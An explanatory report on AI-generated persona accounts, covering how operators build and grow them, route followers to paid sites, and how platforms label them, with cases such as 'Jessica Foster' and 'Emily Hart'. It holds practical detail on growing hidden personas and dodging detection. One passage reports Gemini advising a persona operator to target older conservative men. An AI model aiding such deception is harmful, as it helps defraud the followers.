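# AI-made persona accounts on social media: how they gain followers and what the followers are later used for

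## What synthetic persona accounts are and how they work

A synthetic persona account is a social media account in the name of a person who does not exist, with pictures, videos or text made largely by artificial intelligence (AI). The operator, meaning the individual, firm or group that controls the account, chooses a face, a life story and a subject, then posts as that character. On Instagram or TikTok, the account looks like that of any other fitness model or political commentator, and some of these accounts have hundreds of thousands of followers. Operators use the audience to sell subscriptions and products, earn advertising money, defraud people or promote a political line. The original operator or a buyer can also repurpose the account, which means giving it a new identity, subject or aim while keeping its existing followers.

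The trade press usually calls these accounts "AI influencers". *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) defines an AI influencer as a computer-generated persona that posts, gathers followers and endorses brands as a human creator would. This definition covers personas whether their owners disclose or hide that they are invented, so the two kinds need separate names.

### Open and hidden invention

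A virtual influencer, in the narrow sense, is a character whose owners openly present it as invented. The best known is Lil Miquela, a 19-year-old Brazilian-American who first appeared on Instagram in April 2016. She was made with computer animation, before AI could generate convincing pictures of people. Her makers stayed anonymous for two years, and some followers suspected that a British model was behind the account. In April 2018 a second character appeared to hack the page, and it came out that a Los Angeles start-up called Brud had created both. By then Miquela had close to a million followers, so much of her audience had followed her before knowing who ran the account. She now has 2.5 million, according to *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026).

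Aitana López is a newer case, and she was AI-generated from the start. A Spanish agency, The Clueless, created her after trouble with human models and influencers had disrupted its clients' campaigns. Her Instagram page has about 391,000 followers. She is photorealistic, and a viewer can't tell her from a hidden persona by looking at a single picture. The only difference is that the agency is open about her being AI-generated.

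Owners of virtual influencers also repurpose audiences. Miquela, for example, began in fashion marketing and started releasing pop singles in 2017. In 2025 she fronted a bone marrow charity's campaign, in which the character described being diagnosed with leukaemia. Her followers could know that nobody was ill, so the case is poor evidence about how accounts repurpose audiences they have deceived.

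Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, classify borderline cases by asking whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actor is inauthentic and whether several actors are secretly coordinating. They ask separately whether anyone has disclosed the distortion. A parody account misstates who is speaking just as a hidden persona does, but disclosure lets readers put it in context. They also distinguish anonymity from pretence, since a dissident who withholds a name is not posing as somebody else.

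In September 2026, Instagram replaced its optional "AI creator" label with one that reads "AI-generated profile". The new label applies when the person on the profile "was generated or substantially created with AI", according to a company statement quoted by Net Influencer. It doesn't apply to human creators who merely use AI tools. The old label was ambiguous, according to TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026), because an "AI creator" could be a real woman who edits her pictures with software.

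Unlike a deepfake, which shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened, a synthetic persona depicts no real person who could come forward and deny it. Simple bots differ from synthetic personas because they have hardly any character. *Impression Zombies* (2026) describes accounts on X that swarm around other people's posts or copy them to collect views, and distinguishes them from accounts that make AI content from scratch.

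Synthetic persona accounts most closely resemble older fake profiles that used stolen photographs. A suspicious reader may be able to trace a stolen photograph to its real owner with a reverse image search. Goldstein and DiResta (2022), in *This salesperson does not exist*, point out that a generated face is unique, so the search often turns up nothing. Operators can also choose a face to suit their audience, because websites offer generated portraits by age, sex, ethnicity and emotion.

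### Generated faces in fake profiles, 2019 to 2023

The faces in the early profiles came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks. One turns random numbers into a picture, and the other scores how likely that picture is to be a photograph. Training adjusts the first network until its pictures score about as well as real ones. GANs have existed since 2014. In December 2019, the network-analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab described the first social media campaign known to have used generated faces in bulk, run through a group of Facebook and Instagram accounts. Its posts dealt with President Trump's impeachment, conservative ideology and religion (Tuquero, 2023, *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries influence U.S. elections*).

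Commercial operators adopted the same method. On 13 December 2021, either Goldstein or DiResta, both then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, received a sales message on LinkedIn from a "Keenan Ramsey" of the communications company RingCentral. Her picture showed an earring on only one ear, and her hair blurred into the background. The two researchers found the same face on a website of generated portraits. RingCentral's LinkedIn page listed dozens of other sales staff with similar pictures, and 15 of these had the eyes in the same position, which is typical of images made by the StyleGAN2 generator. The journalist Shannon Bond found that neither Ramsey's supposed employers nor her supposed university had any record of her.

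From there Goldstein and DiResta followed LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" suggestions from one suspect profile to the next, and searched Google for firms that advertised AI-assisted outreach. They stopped at 1,003 profiles, which claimed jobs at 63 or more companies. To check their judgment, they ran 975 of the pictures through software from the detection firm Sensity, which rated 968 as AI-generated with more than 90% confidence. The total is a minimum, since they could only collect faces that looked wrong to them. It also doesn't show what share of LinkedIn profiles are fake, because they searched where fakes were likely instead of sampling all of LinkedIn.

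One set of persona profiles named more than 250 universities between them, with 53 profiles listing New York University. The accounts joined groups and gave over 83,000 likes. Propaganda researchers use the term "backstopping" for giving a persona enough history and everyday activity to pass as real. Some of the operators were outside firms that sold outreach as a service, and a number of the profiles had evidently worked for more than one client. When a profile changed clients, the operator either added the new employer beside the old one or replaced it.

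Reusing a profile in this way repurposes at least its face and biography. Goldstein and DiResta did not count the reused profiles, and LinkedIn restricts who can see a profile's connections, so outsiders don't know whether contacts made for one client were useful to the next. These personas were also used to write to targets one by one, whereas people come to an Instagram persona themselves.

LinkedIn removed almost all of the profiles. Goldstein and DiResta expected the visible flaws to fade as the generators improved, and generated video soon followed still images. In February 2023, Graphika reported that pro-Chinese bot accounts were spreading clips of generated news anchors for an outlet called Wolf News, the first known use of generated video of fictitious people in a state-aligned campaign.

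### Making a persona now

Unlike a LinkedIn profile, which needed one portrait, a persona on Instagram or TikTok needs a steady supply of pictures and clips in which viewers recognise the same person. Producing these is the main thing that newer generators have made easy. In its guide *How to Create an AI Influencer (2026)*, Kapwing, which sells video tools, advises settling the character's looks, voice, personality, subject and visual style before producing posts.

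Higgsfield's *How to Create a Consistent AI Influencer in 2026* lists several ways operators keep a character's face the same across images. The simplest is to supply the same reference picture with every request and change only the scene or the pose. Adobe's *Consistent character generation* recommends this technique for a recurring travel guide or an animated teacher, so its use alone does not reveal an operator's purpose. Another way is to swap the character's face onto a different picture.

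To keep the character's appearance more consistent, the operator trains the generator on the character, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An image model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, and retraining all of them takes a lot of computing. LoRA leaves each grid W unchanged and learns a small correction, so that the model runs on W + BA, where B and A are two thin grids. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 16 needs 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Zirelia, a software project for building such characters, suggests 30 to 50 training pictures with varied light and expressions, all of them generated, so no photographs of a real person are needed. Higgsfield sells a ready-made equivalent that trains on 20 or more portraits.

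Video is harder, and Higgsfield says the real test of each method is whether the face stays the same when the character moves. Its tools let an operator film himself performing a gesture, which the character then repeats with its own face and body, so a persona's body language may come from a real person. Higgsfield adds speech by matching the character's lips to a voice track. Angelo (2026) reported in *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers* that in October 2026 the company made it easier to insert a user-made character into an existing video.

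The text is the last and cheapest part to produce, since a language model can write the biography, the captions and the replies to comments. The Indian student behind "Emily Hart", a pro-Trump persona, used AI for the persona's face, body and captions, according to NDTV's *Indian Student Created MAGA "Influencer" With AI, Made Thousands Of Dollars*. Replies help build what researchers call a parasocial relationship, a follower's one-sided sense of knowing a media figure. Durante argues that followers form these bonds with virtual influencers as they do with celebrities. If followers can feel close to an openly invented character, they should feel close at least as easily to one they believe is real, though this is an inference.

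### Reaching strangers, and counting them

A new account has no followers, so on older social networks almost no one would have seen its posts. Short-video feeds changed this by showing videos to people who don't follow the account. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) describes how this works for reels, its short videos. Software first shows a reel to a small group of non-followers who seem likely to enjoy it, and measures how long they watch and whether they like, share or comment. The best performers go to a somewhat larger group, and the best of those to a larger one still, and so on. TikTok works similarly. Finishing a long video counts as a strong signal, and neither follower count nor earlier hits directly affect ranking, according to TikTok, although accounts with many followers still tend to get more views.

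Each video is a fresh attempt, and a poor one does little harm to the next, which favours anyone who can make many videos cheaply. Instagram offers "trial reels", which go only to non-followers, so an operator can test several versions of a character before existing followers see them. To show what the system can do, Instagram cites a home-cooking account that went from nothing to over two million followers in less than a year. The company chose that example to advertise the feature, so it shows the best case rather than the usual result.

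Under its September 2026 label policy, Instagram stops recommending a profile to non-followers if it identifies the profile as an unlabelled AI person. The profile stays online, and its existing followers, including those gained before the policy, still see its posts. The operator can restore recommendations by adding the label or winning an appeal. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* predicts that unlabelled profiles will find it much harder to gain followers.

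View and follower counts measure different things. One person can view a video many times, while a follower is an account that pressed a button once, perhaps years ago, and may never have looked again. An account is also not always a person. Expert Forum (2026), a Romanian research group, examined viral political videos on TikTok from ordinary political accounts, not synthetic personas. Between 1 April and 11 May 2026, the videos drew 101.9 million views, while the accounts that posted them had 267,799 followers in total, or about 380 views per follower. Of those followers, 53.1% (about 142,000) had never posted a video, so there were no videos by which to judge them. Some will be people who only watch, so the figure does not measure fakery.

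Followers are also for sale. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom COE) in Riga have bought them to see whether the platforms notice. In an early test, they spent 300 euros on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, each priced separately, according to NATO StratCom COE. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round, from autumn 2025. About 252 euros bought more than 100,000 fake interactions from over 30,000 accounts, and after four weeks most platforms had left the majority in place, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prohibits trade in fake followers and views, but only where the buyer knew or should have known they were fake and uses them to misrepresent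 the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose.

Bought followers make an account look established, but they will not buy a subscription or change their vote. People can also buy whole accounts that already have a real audience through account markets, which are sites and chat groups where accounts are traded. Buyers cannot tell from the follower count alone whether an account's audience is real.

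### From creation to sale

An operator creates an account, builds a following and may then earn money from it, often through a funnel, which leads viewers of free posts to a place where they pay. After that, the operator can carry on as before, change the account's purpose or sell it. Accounts used in an influence operation (an organised attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it) may never earn anything, and a platform can delete an account at any time.

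Some stages are much easier to document than others. Anyone who scrolls through an account's page can see its creation and growth, but earnings are known mainly from operators, who have reasons to exaggerate. A change of purpose is the hardest to establish because it requires a record of the account from before and after, and an operator can change the name and delete the old posts in an afternoon. Even a careful study of a thousand accounts at a single point in time will miss nearly all such changes.

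How much of this work a person still does also varies. In the least automated case, someone uses AI tools by hand, choosing each picture and publishing each post. In a scripted pipeline, software drafts pictures and captions on a schedule and a person approves them, perhaps dozens at a time. An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little or no human approval. Such an agent would choose the account's subjects, reply to followers and change the persona's character in response to audience figures.

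Common labels for these accounts obscure how automated they are. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the research group AI Forensics, uses "agentic AI accounts" for accounts that mass-produce AI content. A person usually still runs these accounts, and they need not have a persona. Some tools for building a more independent system are on sale, however. The Information reported that Higgsfield has connected its video generator to Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, so that the agent can order videos itself, which removes one manual step. Followers see the same posts however the account is run, so evidence of how automated it is has to come from operators, their software or the platforms' logs.

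## Single accounts traced by reporters

"Jessica Foster" is an AI-generated persona, presented as a blonde soldier in the United States Army, whose Instagram account passed a million followers in about four months. The operator, whom no reporter has identified, posted AI-generated pictures of her and directed men to a page selling photographs of her feet. The Washington Post investigated the account in March 2026, and its report also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*. *Post-truth and beyond* (Diaz, 2026) had described the account in Fast Company a week earlier. Much of the later coverage repeats these two reports, so agreement between outlets is weaker confirmation than it looks.

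### Jessica Foster

The sources disagree about when the account began. The Washington Post dates the first video to Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, while Diaz says the profile went live on 14 December. An editor's note in *Incident 1422* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, mentions the conflict and uses the earlier date because the catalogue's rules give priority to the first harm. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Men Humiliated After Being Duped by AI Foot Fetish Model* also dates Foster's first posts to November. Either way, the account reached a million followers in three or four months.

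In the first video, Foster sat beneath an American flag in a tight shirt, and the caption asked for comments from every "straight guy that likes a American army girl". Comments help a reel reach strangers. The account then posted more than 50 photos and videos, gaining an average of nearly 20,000 followers per post.

Many of the posts placed Foster beside famous people or in that week's news. They showed her walking along a tarmac with President Trump on the first day of the American strikes on Iran, holding the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and meeting Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and Melania Trump. Other posts featured pillow fights in the barracks, bawdy jokes and many pictures of her feet. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, an organisation that researches deepfakes, told the Post that newer generators make it easier to place such a character next to real public figures.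 He thought her apparent closeness to power set her apart from other beautiful women online, real or AI-made.

Faked pictures with famous people also brought Foster press attention. After the operator posted images of her with Trump and Lionel Messi at a White House reception for the football club Inter Miami, sports outlets in Spain and Latin America covered her, followed by television and national newspapers. Diaz first came across her in the Spanish sports press. The coverage also advertised the account, and nobody knows how many of its million followers arrived after reading that she was fake.

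The pictures contained mistakes that anyone familiar with the Army could spot. The name tape on her combat uniform read "JESSICA", but soldiers wear their surnames. Her insignia variously marked her as a staff sergeant, a Ranger school graduate or a one-star general. In one picture she gave a speech to the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. Users of Reddit's military forum noticed an Air Force logo where a rank badge should have been, according to Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers*. Veterans and users of the conservative forum Free Republic also worked out that she was fake, and an Army spokeswoman could find no record of her.

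The account still kept growing, since few Instagram users know how a name tape should read. The operator never labelled the account as AI.

### The subscription funnel

Foster's operator earned money outside Instagram, which is strict about nudity. OnlyFans, the most popular subscription site for adult material, allows nudity. It told the British regulator Ofcom that all of its sexually explicit pictures and videos are behind a paywall, so users can't come across them by accident as they might elsewhere. Sellers there therefore benefit from finding customers on another site first.

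Operators use Instagram to find paying subscribers. Instagram recommends a reel to a stranger, who opens the profile and follows a link to a page that sells subscriptions. Subscribers can then tip, unlock more pictures or pay for a reply. Foster's page promised an answer to every message, so the operator was selling conversation with her as well as her photographs.

Most followers never pay, so the follower count is a poor guide to income. If one in a thousand of Foster's followers had subscribed, the operator would have had about 1,000 customers, but if only one in ten thousand had, there would have been about 100. Outsiders don't know the real figure. Diaz found that tips on a single OnlyFans post could exceed $100. Foster's later page on another site, Fanvue, collected more than 10,000 likes within days, but likes don't show how many people paid, and Fanvue declined to give the Post any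 information about the account.

OnlyFans does not allow accounts for invented people. Each account must belong to a verified adult, who may post AI-generated or AI-altered pictures only if the pictures clearly show that adult and carry a label such as "#ai", according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. The company's chief executive, Keily Blair, described the same policy in a Financial Times interview summarised in Identity Week's *OnlyFans we only allow creators to use AI once verified*.

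Foster's page was still taking money when Diaz asked OnlyFans about it in March. By the time the Post asked about it, the company had removed the page for breaking the rule on verified adults. Reporters don't know who opened the page, though OnlyFans should if it applied its identity check.

The operator moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that accepts fully AI-generated models. Fanvue requires sellers to disclose the use of AI clearly and prominently, which they can do in the profile's bio, a caption or a watermark. At least three moderators judge AI content by a "Reasonable Person's Test", and penalties range from a warning to lost earnings to a permanent ban. Fanvue's *Community Guidelines* (2025) allow sellers to copy a real person's likeness only if that person has given documented consent and had their identity checked.

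Customers can still miss the disclosure. According to Fanvue's *How do I know if a creator is AI?*, the AI tag is at the bottom of the bio, below the operator's own text, and a subscriber who overlooked it can't get a refund on the ground that the creator is AI. Fanvue's label describes such models as "generated or enhanced", which would also fit a real woman who retouches her photographs. The operator listed Foster's location as Fort Bragg, an army base in North Carolina, and assured visitors to her page that she was not a robot. Followers who stayed on Instagram never saw the label.

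The Instagram account lasted little longer than the OnlyFans page. After the Post asked the operator for comment, a new picture appeared on Wednesday 18 March, showing Foster on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Instagram removed the account the next day, according to La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026). Meta, Instagram's parent company, confirmed that the account had broken the platform's policies, according to Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*. Neither article identifies the exact rule, though La Sicilia thinks it concerned deceptive and inauthentic behaviour and suspects that press attention contributed to the removal. The operator lost direct access to the million followers, apart from any who had already subscribed on Fanvue.

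By October 2026, content mills were making thousands of patriotic reels for Facebook during the war with Iran, many of them showing AI-made troops, according to *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Emily Hart

Foster's operator did not answer reporters, but the man behind "Emily Hart", a persona presented as a Trump-supporting nurse who went ice fishing in a bikini, has talked at length. He is 22, goes by Sam and is in his final year of medical school in northern India. Ej Dickson published his story in WIRED on 21 April 2026, as summarised in ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026). Dickson and Sam also appear in KQED's podcast *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. Most of what is known about his methods and income comes from his own account.

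Sam had sold study notes, coached people in fitness and made AI clips for YouTube before he noticed an Instagram account with a very large audience. On it, a blonde military woman posted pictures of herself with Trump. He did not name her, but the description fits Foster. He first tried to create a persona of an Indian woman, but Google's Gemini could not draw one convincingly. In his experience, Indian men also spend less online than Americans do.

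He then asked Gemini for advice. According to a transcript he gave WIRED, the reply included the claim that conservative content was a "cheat code" because older conservative men in the United States often have more money to spare and are more loyal. A Gemini spokesperson said the chatbot is designed to give neutral responses that favour no ideology.

Hart began in January 2026 as a fairly generic nurse from Buffalo living in New York. Sam told KQED that the first private messages came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies, and he turned her towards politics, with daily captions against abortion and immigration that he did not believe. This repurposed the account in a small way, though it had hardly any audience yet.

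He spent between 30 minutes and an hour a day on the posts. He mostly avoided video, which looked less convincing. Gemini made mistakes with eyes and hair, so he gave Hart sunglasses, even indoors and at night, and a red "Make America Great Again" cap that covered much of her hair and showed her politics.

He also raised viewing figures by inserting a split-second picture of Hart in a swimsuit into reels of four to six seconds that showed her in ordinary clothes. Viewers replayed the reels repeatedly to catch it, and the extra watching time helped the reels spread. Sam says his ordinary reels got 200 or 300 views, while these got between 10,000 and 50,000.

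His totals are far larger. He told KQED that the account took three weeks to gain its first thousand followers, grew to 14,000 or 15,000 the next week, and drew 20 million views. Fox News' *She didn't exist, but the money did* reports that he told WIRED single reels reached three, five or even ten million. The Fox article puts the account at 10,000 followers after a month.

If those figures are right, he gained roughly one follower for every 1,300 to 2,000 views. The replay trick explains part of the gap between views and followers, since one viewer might play a reel six times. Sam described his captions as "rage bait" and said that liberals who came to criticise Hart still made her more visible. Foster's operator, who relied on staged meetings with famous people, gained far more followers.

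Nobody can now check the numbers Sam gave, because Instagram removed the account in February for "fraudulent" activity. After WIRED's story appeared, one X user objected that Hart had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post, but that person may have been looking at her Facebook page, which was still online.

He says he earns a few thousand dollars a month, mostly from Fanvue subscriptions and tips, plus some T-shirt sales. Tips of $10 and $20 astonished him, and one man sent $50. Gemini refuses to make explicit pictures, so he generated those with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He answered subscribers, who had paid for a response, using a Fanvue tool that drafts replies from earlier chats. He left most of the 100 to 300 daily Instagram messages unanswered.

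Sam says he told paying customers that Hart was AI, and that many did not mind. He offers as direct evidence two or three messages from men who suspected she was AI but would support her anyway because she supported Trump. He has an obvious reason to remember it that way. Dickson told KQED that subscribers often asked whether Hart was real, then wrote about their loneliness, their marriages and relatives who had died. She thought Sam felt guilty about deceiving them. Both accounts could be true of different customers.

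He also tried a liberal woman with dyed red hair, a nose ring and a coffee cup in Brooklyn. She flopped, and Sam concluded that liberals recognise AI pictures while Trump's supporters "fall for it". The comparison can't support that. Dickson noticed that the liberal character was much less developed than Hart, and Sam already knew how to write for Trump's supporters when he launched her. Two personas are also a very small sample from which to judge two electorates.

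### Accounts grown with celebrity photographs

Another group of operators used pictures of famous people without political content. In December 2025, the Instagram account @ayannasoblack began showing a young woman with very dark skin, which the operator attributed to "South Sudan Genetics". The investigative outlet Indicator traced the account's growth. On 7 December, the operator posted a picture of her in bed with a man who looked exactly like the porn actor Johnny Sins. The next day, a picture of her in a gym with the actor Dwayne Johnson got over 525,000 likes. A set of three pictures with the wrestler and actor John Cena, posted on 12 December, got more than 3.2 million, and the account soon had hundreds of thousands of followers.

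Indicator found about half a dozen such accounts, with roughly a million Instagram followers between them. Their operators had faked pictures of the personas with Cristiano Ronaldo, Elon Musk, Mike Tyson, Sydney Sweeney and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, among others. All but one of the accounts had a Fanvue profile where people could pay for explicit material. Most did not disclose on Instagram that the women were AI-generated, and on Fanvue the operators appeared to have arranged their bios to partly hide this.

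Like Foster's meetings with Messi and Trump, these pictures attract people who weren't looking for the woman in them. John Cena's fans stop at a picture of him, and the operator gets some of that attention, which explains why an account with no history could collect millions of likes in its first days. Indicator could see the Fanvue profiles but not their earnings, so it couldn't tell whether these fans go on to buy synthetic nudes.

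### Janie, a test persona

In August 2026 Olivia Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran a persona of her own and published the results. The persona, "Janie", was a 19-year-old with curly red hair who was supposedly going through sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama, a yearly event with a large TikTok audience. Moore (2026) reports in *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* that she spent $100 on credits and about half an hour a day. She used ChatGPT to draw the character and help write the scripts, and other companies' models to make the video.

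Janie had 1,300 followers within a week, and her videos averaged tens of thousands of views. The first drew almost 100,000. About 70% of commenters called her adorable and 30% called her AI. By the second day, Reddit users had noticed that her dresser had three drawers in one video and four in another, and that the lettering on her T-shirt was gibberish. Moore lowered the resolution of the next video because one commenter had remarked on how clear the picture was. She had also avoided a video model from TikTok's parent company because she expected TikTok to recognise that model's output more easily.

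Moore broke TikTok's rules by not labelling the videos as AI-made. TikTok labelled eight of the 20 itself, with no visible effect on views or comments. It did warn her about an undisclosed advertisement for a shop she had made up as a joke.

Most commenters agreed within days that Janie was AI, and they kept watching. They criticised the script, asked for the story to continue and mostly reacted kindly when Moore appeared as herself at the end. According to the description accompanying Watson's (2026) Fox News report, *An AI-generated influencer entered Alabama 'RushTok'*, thousands of fans could not tell the difference. That is hard to reconcile with Moore's account of how quickly they did.

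Moore reports her failures as well as her successes, which few operators do. But she chose an event that already had an audience, she had tried a similar character the year before, and her firm invests in this kind of technology. Janie also had far fewer followers than Foster, and Moore never tried to sell them anything.

### Why case reports mislead

Reporters find accounts that have already succeeded. Foster made the news because she had a million followers, which was far from typical even among AI-made pro-Trump accounts. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that The New York Times counted at least 304 such accounts on TikTok, the bigger of which had passed 35,000 followers. Sam's Indian woman and liberal personas are known only because he mentioned them. These cases prove that one person with cheap tools can build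 a large audience in weeks, but they don't show how likely that is.

Few operators are known, even by a pseudonym. Without a name, a reporter can't tell whether six similar accounts belong to one person or to six, or whether the operator has sold an account. The two who spoke had finished with their personas, and each had something to protect. Sam worried about his medical career, and Moore was writing on her firm's website.

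Comments are the usual evidence that followers believed in a persona, but they are weak evidence. Foster's posts drew more than 100,000 comments. Even if each had come from a different person, about nine in ten of her followers would never have commented. Some who did called her AI. An admiring comment may come from someone who suspects the truth and doesn't care, like the men who wrote to Sam, or from someone playing along, as many of Janie's viewers did. It may also come from a bot, since comments can be bought. According to the subheading of Diaz's article, Foster duped a million people, but in the text Diaz writes only that thousands left comments that seemed genuine.

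Reporters also rarely follow an audience long enough to see it put to a new use. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer that operators could turn accounts like Foster's into a "bot army" for propaganda, and that Foster's might move on from selling foot pictures. No reporter saw that happen. Foster's operator moved payments to another site but kept the character and the product, and Sam went on selling Hart until Instagram removed her main account. Both accounts were gone after a few months, which left no large Instagram following to use for another purpose.

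## Platform audits: how many accounts there are and how many are labelled

In 2025 AI Forensics set up accounts on TikTok and Instagram, collected what the platforms showed them, and worked out how much of it was AI-made and who had posted it. This let it look beyond accounts that were already famous. The two resulting studies remain the most detailed evidence on accounts that mass-produce AI content, a wider group than synthetic persona accounts.

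### Search results in three countries

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* covers June 2025. The researchers searched in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags about Trump, Zelensky, the Pope, history and health, and kept the top 30 results for each. None of the hashtags mentions AI, so the results show what people find without looking for AI content. They used search rather than the main feed because the feed depends heavily on what a user has watched before. Two coders judged each post separately, without seeing its caption or labels, and after some practice they disagreed on about 4% of posts.

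About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and more than 80% of that imagery was photorealistic. Instagram's results contained only 13 different AI posts, perhaps because its search mixes reels with ordinary photographs.

The researchers called an account "agentic" if its ten latest posts were all AI imagery. They examined 153 accounts. Of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from agentic accounts and nine from accounts that mostly post ordinary material. The test is based only on posts, so it can't measure how much of the work a person did.

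About half of the AI videos on TikTok had a label or some other disclosure. Creators had added all but one of the labels. The unlabelled share was 58% on 16 June and 41% on 26 June. Creators are unlikely to have changed their habits in ten days, so the difference mostly shows how much such rates depend on which videos rank. On Instagram, three of the 13 posts had a label.

### Following 354 TikTok accounts

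In the second study, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) tracked accounts instead of hashtags, and only on TikTok. They opened a new account in Italy and trained its For You feed, the recommended videos that users see first. To do this, they watched a few dozen AI posts from accounts they already knew, then scrolled, playing AI videos to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. TikTok then recommended more AI videos. After three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025, they took the account names from the viewing history. This snowball sampling, in which known cases lead to new ones, produced 383 accounts, of which they could monitor 354 daily from 13 August to 13 September.

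The project page for AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) reports more than 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views, counted over the accounts' lifetimes. Only 9,898 of the 43,798 posts date from the monitored month, when 205 accounts posted and 123 did not. Nearly two thirds of the accounts were opened in 2025, and 129 had more than 10,000 followers when monitoring began.

Views were spread very unevenly across accounts. The ten most-viewed accounts collected about 346 million views in the month, mostly with animals, toddlers, cartoons and clickbait stories. None of them was among the ten accounts that posted most, half of which averaged fewer than 2,500 views per post. Across the sample, the correlation between posting and views was weak (0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation between posting and gaining followers was stronger, at 0.57. This is consistent with operators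 building an audience by posting a lot, although operators also have more reason to post when their accounts are growing.

Nearly a third of the accounts, including five of the ten that posted most, sexualised women's bodies, and some of the figures shown had childlike features. None of the ten most-viewed accounts specialised in women's bodies. The researchers warn that their method inflated the share of sexualised accounts, because TikTok recommended more such videos once they had watched a few to the end. Their choice of location similarly raised the share of accounts in Italian, which was 22%.

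The study therefore can't show how many synthetic personas there are on TikTok. At most 354 of the monitored accounts could be personas, and the true number is probably far lower. About two thirds of them repeated one kind of content, but that content could be, for example, politicians drawn as toddlers. Accounts showing women didn't necessarily have a recurring character either, and 22 of the 383 specialised in clips of young women on crowded metro trains. Stanusch and colleagues describe only a few accounts that kept one character throughout, wrote as "I" and posed as an influencer. TikTok as a whole could have more than 354 personas, because the sample contains only what one trained feed showed. Some operators ran several accounts, so there were fewer operators than accounts.

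### How many posts had a label

To measure labelling, Stanusch and colleagues treated every post from an account that published only AI content as an AI post, which gave them about 25,000. Creators had switched on TikTok's AI label for 30% of these and mentioned AI in the description of another 12%. TikTok itself had labelled 1.4%, and 55% had no label or disclosure.

The 1.4% slightly understates TikTok's efforts, because it had less reason to label posts that creators had already labelled. It still labelled only about 2.4% of the posts that creators had left unlabelled.

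Only 38 creators (10%) labelled every post, while 229 labelled some and 112 labelled none. By a less strict measure, 29% of the creators who labelled any posts labelled more than nine in ten of them.

Neither study found that labelled videos reached fewer people. The researchers saw AI hashtags disappear from descriptions for a day and then return, which may mean that some creators feared losing reach. Commenters did not make up for the missing labels. At least one of the first 50 commenters mentioned AI or questioned whether the post was real in only 16.5% of posts with comments, and sexualised videos were among those that drew the fewest such remarks.

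Shortly before the study came out, TikTok disclosed that 1.3 billion posts on its platform carried AI labels and announced a setting that lets users see less AI content. Stanusch and colleagues want TikTok to publish the percentage of AI posts that it detects and that creators disclose, because the total doesn't show how many it misses. They also doubt the setting will work well, since TikTok can only filter out videos it has recognised as AI.

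### Where a label comes from

The simplest way to label a post as AI-made is for the creator to switch on the label when uploading. TikTok also accepts a hashtag, a caption or a sticker. A hashtag may be hidden until viewers expand the description, although 85% of the accounts in the second study that mentioned AI in a description did so near the start. These methods rely on creators being honest, and operators who hide that a persona is AI-made have an obvious reason not to be.

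A label can also come from markers in the file. Many image and video generators attach metadata, information stored with a picture but not visible in it. The industry standard, Content Credentials, records which tool made the file and signs the record so that others can detect tampering. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identified nine platforms that mention looking for such signatures, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. A screenshot doesn't carry over the original file's metadata. Google's SynthID is more durable because it alters the picture itself, in a pattern that software can read but people can't see.

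The platform must also check for the right marker. Instagram recognised some pictures made with Meta AI, its parent company's image tool, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, the press standards body whose metadata field Meta AI uses.

Finally, a platform can run a classifier, which is software that estimates whether AI made a picture or video from the content alone, without needing a marker. Classifiers miss some AI-made content and flag some that is real. YouTube introduced one in May 2026 and lets creators remove a label based on the classifier, but not one based on firmer evidence such as Content Credentials.

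### Testing the platforms with known AI files

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 images and videos that it knew were AI-made on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, so it didn't have to judge by eye which posts should be labelled. The platforms labelled 169 of them. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. TikTok, Meta and Pinterest did not dispute the findings and told Indicator, without going on the record, that labelling would improve.

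Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram did worst, labelling 15 of 105 (14%).

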